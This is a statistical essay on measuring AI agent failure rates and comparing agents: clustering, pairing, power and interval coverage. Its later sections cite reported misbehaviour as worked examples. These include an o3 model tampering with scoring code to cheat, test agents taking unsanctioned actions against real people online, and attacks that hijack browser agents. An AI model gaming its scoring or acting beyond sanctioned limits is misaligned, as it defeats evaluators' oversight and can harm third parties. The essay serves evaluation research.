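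Var(d̄) = 2τ²(1 − r)/M + 2σ²/(MN)

Suppose two agents each make 10 runs on the running example's 40 tasks, and their failure rates differ by 6 points. Both have τ² = σ² = 0.045, r is 0.8, and the tasks are independent for now:

| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from tasks | 0.002250 | 0.000450 |
| Variance from runs | 0.000225 | 0.000225 |
| Standard error of the difference | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |
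| z for a 6-point gap | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The *z-score* is the gap divided by its standard error, and values beyond 1.96 are significant at the 5% level. In these data, the gap is therefore significant with pairing but not without it. With the t multiplier for 40 tasks, the paired 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 11.3 points.

In this example, runs account for 9% of the variance of one agent's score but a third of the variance of the paired difference. With a single run per task, pairing would lower the standard error only from 6.7 to 5.2 points. For the same costs, the best number of runs per task is 1/√(1 − r) times the best number for a single agent's score, or 2.2 times in this example.

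When each agent runs once per task, there is a shortcut. Tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail don't favour either of them, so only the disagreements count. If A alone succeeds on W_A tasks and B alone on W_B, the z-score is approximately

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

Wang shows that this agrees closely with both the paired formula and a bootstrap over tasks. If two agents disagree on 100 of 500 tasks and A wins 60 of those, A leads by 4 percentage points and z is 2.0.

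### When the tasks come in families

Paired differences can be correlated within a family, just as scores can. The clustered formula is the same as for a single agent, with differences in place of failure rates:

SE = (1/M) × √( G/(G − 1) × Σ_g [ Σ_(i in g) (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

Miller gives this formula without the G/(G − 1) correction. Suppose the two agents' true rates in the running example have a correlation of 0.8, both across families and across tasks within a family. Accounting for families then raises the paired standard error from 2.6 to 3.6 points, so the 6-point gap has a z of 1.7 and is no longer significant.

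At the same overall correlation of 0.8, the standard error depends on how the agents differ across families. If the relative difficulty of the eight families is the same for both agents, family differences cancel completely and the standard error stays at 2.6 points. If the agents instead differ only in which families are hard for them, it is 5.0 points, no smaller than in an unpaired comparison that ignores families. The second pattern is plausible when developers have trained one agent heavily on one kind of work, such as retail requests. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the differences between the agents' scores cluster by family, even if they already know whether the scores themselves do.

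### Run noise, shared seeds and shared days

Running both agents with the same environment seeds can reduce the noise in a comparison. If both face the same impatient simulated user, both may fail more often, and the shared part of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Giving both language models the same sampling seed does not remove run noise, because different models turn the same random numbers into different words.

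Let ω² be the variance between seeds within a task, S the number of seeds per task, and r_s the correlation between the agents' responses to those seeds. Seeds then contribute 2ω²(1 − r_s)/(MS) to the variance of the difference. Suppose that seeds cause a third of the running example's run variance and r_s is 0.8. The paired standard errors are:

| Design | Separate seeds | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
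| Ten seeds per task, one run on each | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| One seed per task, ten runs on it | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |

Sharing seeds matters most when each task has only one. It reduces noise only if both agents respond to a seed in similar ways. If the seed determines which tool calls fail, as in Sakib's study, two agents that make their calls in a different order could have different steps fail, and r_s might then be close to zero. If seeds that help one agent tend to hurt the other, sharing them makes the comparison noisier. As long as each task has its own seeds, the paired formula accounts for all of these effects because it uses the differences.

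The formula does not account for a shock that shifts all of one agent's results together. Suppose evaluators test one agent on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and each day shifts the whole suite's failure rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The true standard error of the difference rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points, but the calculated standard error stays at 2.6 because the shift moves all 40 differences equally. Evaluators can avoid most of this error by alternating the two agents' runs on the same servers, but they can't do that when comparing a new agent with a score that someone else published months ago.

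### How much pairing and averaging have gained

Wang measured the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, for typical pairs of language models with about 50% accuracy. "Averaging" means averaging enough answers to each problem to remove most of the run noise:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
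| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the detectable difference by about a quarter, but together they reduce it by a factor of three to six. Pairing removes shared difficulty and averaging removes run noise, so if only one is used, the remaining source still dominates. If half of each model's variance lies between problems, the last row implies a correlation of roughly 0.74 to 0.93 between the models' true success rates, a range that includes the running example's 0.8.

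Wang's other example compares two models trained differently from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Model B scores higher on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks throughout training, but every point on the training curves uses the same tasks, so the steady lead doesn't account for uncertainty about how the models would compare on new ones. An unpaired bootstrap found no clear winner. A paired one gave a z of 1.7 with one attempt per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging five attempts would produce about that increase if nearly all the noise came from runs.

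These standard errors don't account for clustering by code repository. If one training method helps mainly with some repositories, the z of 3.5 is too high, but the published results don't show by how much.

A significant difference between two trained models also doesn't prove that one training method is better. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their random training seed. On one question-answering test, more of these pairs differed significantly than random sampling of questions and answers would explain. Developers comparing methods need several training runs of each.

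With enough repeated answers, even a tiny difference between two models becomes statistically significant, although it may be too small to matter. Wang describes two models that answer every true-or-false question correctly 60% and 61% of the time, respectively. If users could take a majority vote over many answers, both models would be right almost every time.

### A base model and its fine-tuned version

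Milletarì and Kundu compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after fine-tuning, using their benchmark of five business scenarios. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3.9 points in retail, 14.5 in banking support, and 8.6 to 9.3 in the other three. The standard errors of these gains are 0.8 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 points for each model's scores.

The published errors are probably this much smaller because they omit variation in the gain from task to task, although pairing could in principle explain such a large reduction. The success rates and their standard errors are enough to calculate each model's run noise. With 20 runs per task, run noise alone gives a standard error for the gain of 0.8 points in retail, 1.2 in banking support and 1.1 in each of the other three. All five match the published values, so those values appear to include no task-to-task variation.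 The errors therefore cover only the fixed-suite target, although most of the paper's framework concerns performance on new tasks.

The gain seems to vary between tasks. In banking support, the fine-tuned model did better on 69 tasks, worse on 28 and the same on 7. Some of those declines must be due to chance, but Milletarì and Kundu found individually significant changes, for better or worse, on 46 of the 104 tasks. A standard error for new banking tasks would have to be calculated from the 104 paired differences.

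The five published gains allow a rough estimate of the gain on new scenarios. They average 9.0 points, and their spread gives a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with about 0.5 points from run noise alone. Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.1 points. With only five scenarios, the paired 95% interval is wide, about 4 to 14 points, but it excludes zero.

The improvement was no longer significant when the models had five attempts at each task and needed only one success. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that fine-tuning mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

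### How large a difference an evaluation can detect

*Power* is the probability that an evaluation finds a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, evaluators need

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [2τ²(1 − r) + 2σ²/N] / δ²

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 adds enough margin for the observed difference to clear that threshold 80% of the time. For a 6-point difference between the running example's agents, this gives:

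| Design | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, ten runs per task | 59 |
| Unpaired, ten runs per task | 216 |
| Paired, one run per task | 236 |

Evaluators with a fixed suite can solve the formula for the smallest difference they can detect. At 80% power, this is 2.8 times the standard error, or 7.3 points for the 40 tasks. When tasks come in families, evaluators use the clustered standard error instead, and with a correlation of 0.8 at both levels the smallest detectable difference rises to 10 points.

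When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the gap. If the true gap were 3 points, only about one in five evaluations with 40 independent tasks would produce a significant result, and the estimated gap in those evaluations would be 5.1 points or more.

Miller uses the same formula to recommend that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, citing an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example assumes no run noise, a variance of 1/12 for each model's question scores and a correlation of 0.5. The paired variance should then be 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. Correcting this reduces the requirement to 727 questions. In a related example with 198 questions, the same correction changes the detectable difference from 13.2 to 12.9 points with one answer per question, and from 7.5 to 6.8 points with ten. The general advice still stands,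 since many agent suites have fewer than 100 tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times evaluators should run each agent on all of SWE-bench Verified to detect small gains. At the median run noise in their experiments, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Across the range of noise they observed, detection takes 2 to 13 runs for a 2-point gain and 8 to 51 for a 1-point gain.

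Their calculation uses only the variance between whole passes through the suite, so it applies to differences on those 500 tasks. For new tasks, there is also uncertainty because the difference between the agents' success rates varies from task to task, and reruns cannot remove it. With a between-task variance of 0.11, about the value for the agent DeepSWE-preview, and a correlation of 0.8 between the agents' success rates, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.7 points, even with unlimited runs. Detecting a 2-point gain would require a correlation of about 0.9, which is more likely between two versions of the same agent than between unrelated agents. These figures ignore any clustering by repository, which would usually increase the smallest detectable gap.

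### Why overlapping error bars do not settle a comparison

Checking whether two agents' error bars overlap, as readers often do, can miss a significant difference. In the running example, each agent's 95% interval extends 6.9 points to either side of its failure rate, so the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 13.8 points. In a paired comparison, a gap of 5.1 points is already significant.

Part of the discrepancy would remain even if the agents had attempted different tasks. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, a difference is significant once it reaches 2.77 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92. Slightly overlapping intervals can therefore still mean a significant difference. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two intervals that just touch correspond to a P value of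 about 0.006.

With shorter bars, readers commonly make the opposite mistake and treat a gap between the bars as strong evidence of a difference. Arawjo notes that when AI developers plot error bars at all, they usually extend them by one standard error instead of 1.96. For independent scores, two such bars can have a gap between them even when the P value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence.

No single error bar for an agent works for every comparison on a leaderboard. The standard error of a difference depends on how similar the two agents are, so an agent would need a short bar when compared with a similar agent and a long one when compared with a very different agent. Miller recommends publishing the differences, with their standard errors and the correlation between the scores. If a leaderboard releases results for every task, readers can calculate these for any pair. They should allow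 for the number of pairs, because about two of the 45 pairs among ten equally good agents would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

When only overall scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two agents is about the same as the naive standard error of one score, provided the agents have similar accuracy and run once on each task. Two agents that solve about 70% of 500 tasks would need to differ by roughly 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The rule assumes that tasks are independent.

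### Comparing models rather than whole systems

A company choosing between two finished agents only needs to compare the complete systems, each a language model plus its scaffold. But many published comparisons are meant to show which *model* is better, and the answer can depend on the scaffold.

In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the gap between two models on SWE-bench Verified depended on the scaffold. With a simple scaffold called nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%. Each score averages ten runs on the same 500 tasks, so run noise cannot explain why Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 points to half a point.

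Suppose each model's score shifts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points, depending on how well the model suits the scaffold. With a single scaffold, these shifts add 0.0018 to the variance of the difference between two models' scores, which raises the paired standard error in the running example from 2.6 to 5.0 points. Adding tasks cannot lower it below 4.2 points, because the scaffold's effect on each model stays the same. Averaging over four randomly chosen scaffolds would cut the added variance to a quarter.

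Hardy, Azam and colleagues study this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* using *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing. The method divides the variation in scores into signal, which is relevant to the intended claim, and noise, which can change the ranking for other reasons. *Reliability* is the signal's share of the total, from 0 to 1. For ranking models that each attempt M tasks through each of A scaffolds, it is

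Reliability = V_model / ( V_model + V_fit/A + V_task/M + V_rest/(MA) )

V_model is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_fit measures how much some models gain from particular scaffolds, V_task measures how much models differ in which tasks they solve, and V_rest covers everything else, including run noise. The formula omits any scaffold effect that is equal for every model, because it doesn't change the ranking.

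With unlimited tasks, the last two terms vanish and V_fit/A remains. If V_fit equals V_model, for example, the reliability of a ranking can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four. In a ranking of complete systems, differences between scaffolds and the fit between model and scaffold count as signal, and all the remaining noise shrinks with more tasks.

The study covers 22 benchmarks, but only the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had enough data for separate estimates. On those nine, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

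The separate estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the estimated agreement between model rankings from two different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Reliability also depends on which agents are in the ranking. A mixture of very strong and very weak systems is easy to rank, so even with a reliability of 0.99, a paired comparison is still needed to determine whether two neighbouring systems differ significantly.

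For claims about models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues recommend combining benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantages on particular benchmarks partly average out. About 14 tasks from each would give a projected reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Their adjusted model rankings also agreed better than simple average scores did with all four outside benchmarks they checked, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and no single improvement was clearly larger than chance.

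## How ignoring task clustering overstates confidence in failure rates

Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if the 95% interval for its failure rate on new tasks lies entirely below 15%. The running example's agent failed 10% of its 400 runs. Whether it passes depends on how the evaluators compute the interval:

| Calculation | Standard error | Upper end of the interval | Below 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
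| Naive | 1.5 points | 12.9% | Yes |
| Clustered by task | 3.5 points | 16.9% | No |
| Clustered by family, with the t multiplier | 5.2 points | 22.4% | No |

An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 15% should pass such a test about once in 40 evaluations. With the naive interval and a ρ of 0.5, it would pass more than once in five. If 10% of runs still failed, the evaluators would need about 77 independent tasks with ten runs each, or roughly 35 families of five tasks, to bring the task-clustered limit down to 15%.

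### How often the naive interval is right

The coverage of the naive interval follows from two standard errors. Treating the running example's 40 tasks as independent for now, the calculation is:

1. The naive interval extends 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 points to either side of the score.
2. The score's actual standard error for new tasks is 3.52 points.
3. The interval contains the true rate only if the score lands within 2.94/3.52 = 0.84 standard errors of it.
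4. A normally distributed score does so 60% of the time.

The "95%" interval therefore covers the true rate in only about 60% of evaluations. Its coverage falls to 43% once the variance between families is included. Clustering by task alone gives 81% coverage.

For independent tasks, the same steps give a general formula, in which Z is a standard normal variable and the square root contains the design effect:

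Coverage = P( |Z| < 1.96 / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

| Runs per task | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| 5 | 81% | 74% | 64% |
| 10 | 69% | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 28% | 22% | 16% |

The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so adding tasks doesn't improve coverage. It shortens the naive and correct intervals in the same proportion. Adding runs per task makes coverage worse, because the naive interval keeps shrinking while the real uncertainty hardly changes.

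AI labs usually plot one-standard-error bars, which are even shorter and contain the true rate about 68% of the time when the standard error is right. In the running example, a naive bar of that length would contain the true rate only a third of the time.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three language models, with 99 problems and five runs per problem in each dataset. For models with a ρ of 0.59, 0.76 and 0.96, the pooled interval contained the true average 72%, 67% and 60% of the time, close to the 72%, 67% and 63% predicted by the formula. Intervals that kept each problem's runs together contained it 93% to 96% of the time. In their real data, which rank 16 models, comparisons that accounted for this grouping could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

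In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example, pooling 20 runs on each of 20 tasks made the standard error 2.9 times too small, enough to reduce coverage to about 50%. The observed success rate was 48.25%, and the pooled interval, from 43% to 53%, did contain the true average of 50%. A single evaluation can't show that its interval is too short, because such an interval will still contain the true average some of the time.

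D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the coverage of confidence intervals for data with more levels of nesting. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 387 task templates in 15 mobile apps. Each template has many configurations, which vary the user's data, the visual theme and the starting screen. In simulations based on real results from the benchmark, a bootstrap that resampled only the runs had 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling templates raised it to 95%. The 15 apps stayed fixed, so the 95% applies to new templates in the same apps, not to new apps.

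### A guarantee that treats runs as independent

Some evaluators not only report an interval but also certify that an error rate is below a limit. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge whether an agent completed its task. The certificate should ensure, with 95% confidence, that the judge's error rate stays within a chosen limit on the runs it decides without human help.

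The standard certificate treats those runs as independent. On a collection of 32 simple web tasks with a ρ of 0.80, it allowed the judge to decide 98% of runs with an error budget of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of resamples, though the certificate is supposed to limit this to 5%. With a 10% budget, the figure was 6.9%. On their less clustered collections, it was at most 3.2%.

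The evidence against the standard certificate is mixed. In simulations where the true error rate was known, Gan and colleagues could not make the certificate violate its guarantee, even with designs meant to do so. The method's correction for trying 40 thresholds provides a margin that absorbs some of the effect of clustering, whereas an ordinary naive interval has no such margin.

Their data also show that a large number of runs can contain little information. One collection has 520 runs on only 13 command-line tasks and, with a ρ of 0.43, contains about as much information as 30 independent runs. Another has 1,280 tool-use dialogues on 84 tasks, equivalent to about 257 independent dialogues.

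Gan and colleagues instead test each threshold by bootstrapping whole tasks. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, this method exceeded the error budget in at most 1% of trials. Under methods with a strict guarantee for clustered data, the judge could not decide any runs in their real collections. A guarantee that holds under every pattern of clustering can be too conservative to use when there are few tasks.

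### When the agent never fails

The same problem is more severe when evaluators test for a dangerous behaviour and never see it. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on each of 10 scenarios without failing. The usual standard error is zero, so evaluators need another way to bound the failure rate. A 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which evaluators would still see no failures 5% of the time.

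Let μ be the average failure rate over all scenarios of this kind, and suppose that evaluators drew the ten scenarios independently. If every run in every scenario has the same chance of failing, the 1,000 runs are independent:

(1 − μ)^1000 = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%

If the agent instead always fails in some scenarios and never in the others, repeating a scenario adds no information. A clean result means only that none of the ten scenarios was of the bad kind:

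(1 − μ)^10 = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

For a case in between, suppose that the failure probabilities follow the beta distribution with a ρ of 0.5. Under the partial-pooling formula for a single task, the chance of failure on run k, after k − 1 successes in the same scenario, is μ/k. The chance of 100 successes in one scenario is therefore

(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/100)

For ten scenarios, we raise this product to the tenth power and set it equal to 0.05, which gives μ = 5.7%. When μ is small, the product is approximately e^(−5.19μ), where 5.19 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100. One hundred clean runs in a scenario therefore provide about as much evidence as five independent runs, and the whole evaluation provides about as much as 52.

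Whatever the pattern of failure, the upper bound on the failure rate lies between 0.30% and 26%. A scenario with failure probability pᵢ produces N clean runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. The average of this probability over scenarios is lowest, at (1 − μ)^N, when all scenarios are equally risky, and highest, at 1 − μ, when each scenario always or never fails. Evaluators who assume nothing about the pattern can therefore claim only that the rate is below 26%.

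Spreading the runs over more scenarios lowers that figure quickly:

| Design, with no failures | All runs independent | Beta, ρ = 0.5 | Always or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 0.30% | 5.7% | 26% |
| 10 scenarios, 1,000 runs each | 0.03% | 4.0% | 26% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.30% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The beta bound falls from 5.7% to only 4.0% with ten times as many runs of the same ten scenarios, but to 1.0% with ten times as many scenarios and no extra runs.

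The beta bound depends on an assumption about how failures cluster, which data without failures cannot test. For the first design, the bound is 3.2% if ρ is 0.3 and 18% if ρ is 0.9. Results from ordinary question answering give some support for the beta shape. When Tironi and colleagues fitted mixtures of beta distributions to five trials on each of 3,600 science questions, a single beta distribution fitted best by their criterion every time. Those data concern right and wrong answers, and misbehaviour could follow a different pattern.

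A specific feature of a task may trigger misbehaviour nearly every time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks, but in every run of one RE-Bench task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because the agent could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. An evaluation without tasks of that kind could have included thousands of runs and still given a misleadingly low rate.

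In its January note on time horizons, METR also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 "highly diverse" tasks in each range of task lengths. METR doesn't derive this number, but it matches the calculation above, because an agent that succeeds on 300 independent tasks has an upper bound of 1.0% on its failure rate. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. METR asks for diversity because a narrow set of tasks could leave out the type on which the agent fails.

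Scoring errors also have to be much rarer than the failures being measured. METR points out that if 2% of tasks were broken, the best possible score would be 98%, and every model would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero. When the failure is misbehaviour, scoring errors can make an agent look safer than it is. METR looked for cheating by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The two methods together found five cases, of which the inspection caught three and the language model caught four. If a monitor detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record is roughly twice as high.

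### Checking a published failure rate

Readers can check a published rate p even if its error bar is missing or doubtful. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the score for new tasks is p(1 − p)/(MN) times the design effect. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0 and N when ρ is 1, so the standard error lies in the range

√( p(1 − p)/(MN) ) ≤ SE ≤ √( p(1 − p)/M )

The standard error equals the lower limit for the uniform agent and the upper limit for the patchy one. In the running example, these limits are 1.5 and 4.7 points. When ρ is 0.5 and each task has many runs, the standard error is about 70% of the upper limit.

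The upper limit does not depend on N, so readers can calculate it from the failure rate and the number of tasks, M. It assumes the tasks are independent. If they come in families of equal size, replacing M with the number of families gives a safe upper limit, which is 10.6 points in the running example.

Three published rates show how much the check can reveal:

- In one experiment, METR gave o3 a single RE-Bench task 20 times, with a prompt that presented it as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences. The model cheated in 14 of the 20 attempts.
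- In July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found such unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which says that the runs covered two cyber-security challenges.
- An Anthropic system card gives a success rate of 31.5% per attempt for attacks that try to hijack a browser agent, before safeguards. VentureBeat reports that the test covered 129 browser environments.

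| Published rate | Tasks | Lower limit of the standard error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheating, 70% | 1 | 10.2 points | 45.8 points |
| Unsanctioned actions, 8.2% | 2 | 2.5 points | 19.4 points |
| Browser attacks, 31.5% | 129 | 1.3 points with ten attempts each | 4.1 points |

For o3, the naive calculation is right for a claim about that task and prompt. The Wilson interval from the 20 attempts is 48% to 85%, so we can conclude that the model cheats there about half the time or more. The 45.8-point upper limit applies to other tasks, and in practice it means that one task isn't enough to estimate an average over tasks.

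Another problem with the 8.2% rate is that it combines different models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the 122 runs involved seven models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from runs of Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with such actions. If each model had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about half of them. The combined rate doesn't describe any actual model and would change with the mix of models tested.

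However, AISI was describing a security incident, and no error bar is needed for its most important finding, that an agent *can* take such actions. One run is enough to show this under the test conditions, which included internet access and disabled safety filters. Evaluators need many tasks only to estimate how often it would happen.

The browser result is much more informative because it covers 129 environments. Even with the standard error at its upper limit, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 40%, so the attack success rate is clearly high for environments like these. The attacker adapted its method to the agent's responses, so attempts in one environment may influence each other, but the upper limit holds for any correlation within an environment. It would be too low if many environments shared a website or template. If the 129 environments came from 20 equally large groups, the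 upper limit on the standard error would be 10.4 points.

The check is impossible when a developer publishes only a rate. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's only disclosure on such attacks for GPT-5.5 was a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. That would mean the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The rise would be statistically significant with roughly 120 or more independent attack scenarios, but it might not be if the same number of attacks were built from a few templates.

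A paper can also publish a narrow interval without making clear which configurations and tasks it covers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports that 20.6% of completed runs on three scientific tasks fell short of a minimum standard, with a 95% interval from 19.5% to 21.7%. About 5,200 independent runs would give an interval of that width. The interval is wide enough for the same configurations on the same three tasks, and may be too wide. It is probably too narrow for new configurations, because the paper also finds an intraclass correlation of 39% between the scores of runs with the same configuration. If failures are as strongly correlated as scores, the interval should be about one and a half times as wide. For new tasks, the standard error could be as high as 23 percentage points.

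No standard error can correct for scenarios that evaluators selected because the agent misbehaved in them. Anthropic searches simulated deployments for harmful behaviour, publishes the most compelling cases and adds what it calls "rough ballpark" estimates of how often the behaviour occurs. These estimates can show whether a behaviour recurs in a given scenario, but the scenarios are not a random sample of what agents meet in deployment.

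### The dispute over Terminal-Bench's intervals

Wang calls the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper "incorrect" because they include only run noise. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on 90 independent tasks, with five runs per task and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between runs of the same task. Run noise alone gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and including the choice of tasks raises it to 4.1 points. A 95% interval based on run noise would contain the agent's expected score on new tasks only about 58% of the time.

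One can defend the intervals for a claim about exactly these tasks, since adding variance between tasks would make them too wide for that claim. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support this. Their interval based on run noise contained the average over the 99 simulated problems 91% to 95% of the time, but the average over the wider population only 12% to 48% of the time.

Wang accepts that accounting for run noise is enough when evaluators care only about a specific set of questions, but thinks they rarely do. An example from D'Oro and colleagues supports that view. They recorded a leading model's successful action sequences on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, and used a small script to replay them without using any input from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model. The script's score correctly measures performance on those exact tasks, and its run noise would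 be close to zero. On DigiWorld, where the data, theme and starting screen vary, the replayed actions succeeded only 6.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the model.

The intervals are therefore defensible if they are labeled as covering only reruns of the same tasks. A developer tracking one agent on an unchanged version of Terminal-Bench can use them as they are. They are too narrow to support the more common claim that an agent is good at command-line work in general. Even a claim about reruns applies to only one version of the benchmark, since the makers revised 28 tasks for version 2.1.

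Other labels don't make clear which claim the developer intends. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes one from Anthropic: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Taken literally, this means resampling the runs within each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so the bars would cover only run noise. Readers also can't tell from the label whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range".

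### What a report should state

A few lines are enough to prevent most of these misunderstandings. For the running example, they could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Failure rate on new tasks from new families of the same kind |
| Tasks (M) | 40, written by hand |
| Runs (N) | 10 per task, with no exclusions |
| Families (G) | 8, with 5 tasks each |
| Seeds and conditions | A new environment seed for every run; all runs on one day |
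| Clustering level | Family |
| Interval | 10%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 28.6%; Wilson formula with an effective sample size of 33 and the t multiplier for 8 families |
| Per-task results | A file with the outcome, task, family and seed of every run |

The target comes first because it determines the right clustering level. The same 400 outcomes give a standard error of about 1 point for the existing tasks and 5 points for new families, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which one the evaluators calculated. The entry for seeds and conditions shows that all runs took place on one day, so the interval does not include variation between days.

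Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the between-task variance, the within-task variance and ρ alongside the score. Readers can then work out the error bar for either target and decide whether more runs would have helped. When failures are rare or absent, evaluators should also state how they detected failures and give the upper bound on the failure rate under more than one assumption about clustering.

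*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code and research results, gives every rate a 95% interval from a bootstrap over whole problems. Where it also reports a Wilson interval, it marks that interval as too narrow. The study tested its bootstrap on simulated data with the same grouping as its real data, such as 110 instances in 56 problems, and warns that similar intervals may have less than 95% coverage. The simulation required no calls to a language model, so similar tests should cost little.

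Per-task results are the most useful item because readers can use them to recalculate everything else. Readers who disagree with the evaluators about the target or the grouping can compute their own interval. Per-task results also show where the failures are. In the running example, two of the eight families account for 32 of the 40 failures, which matters more than the average to a company that plans to use the agent for either kind of work.
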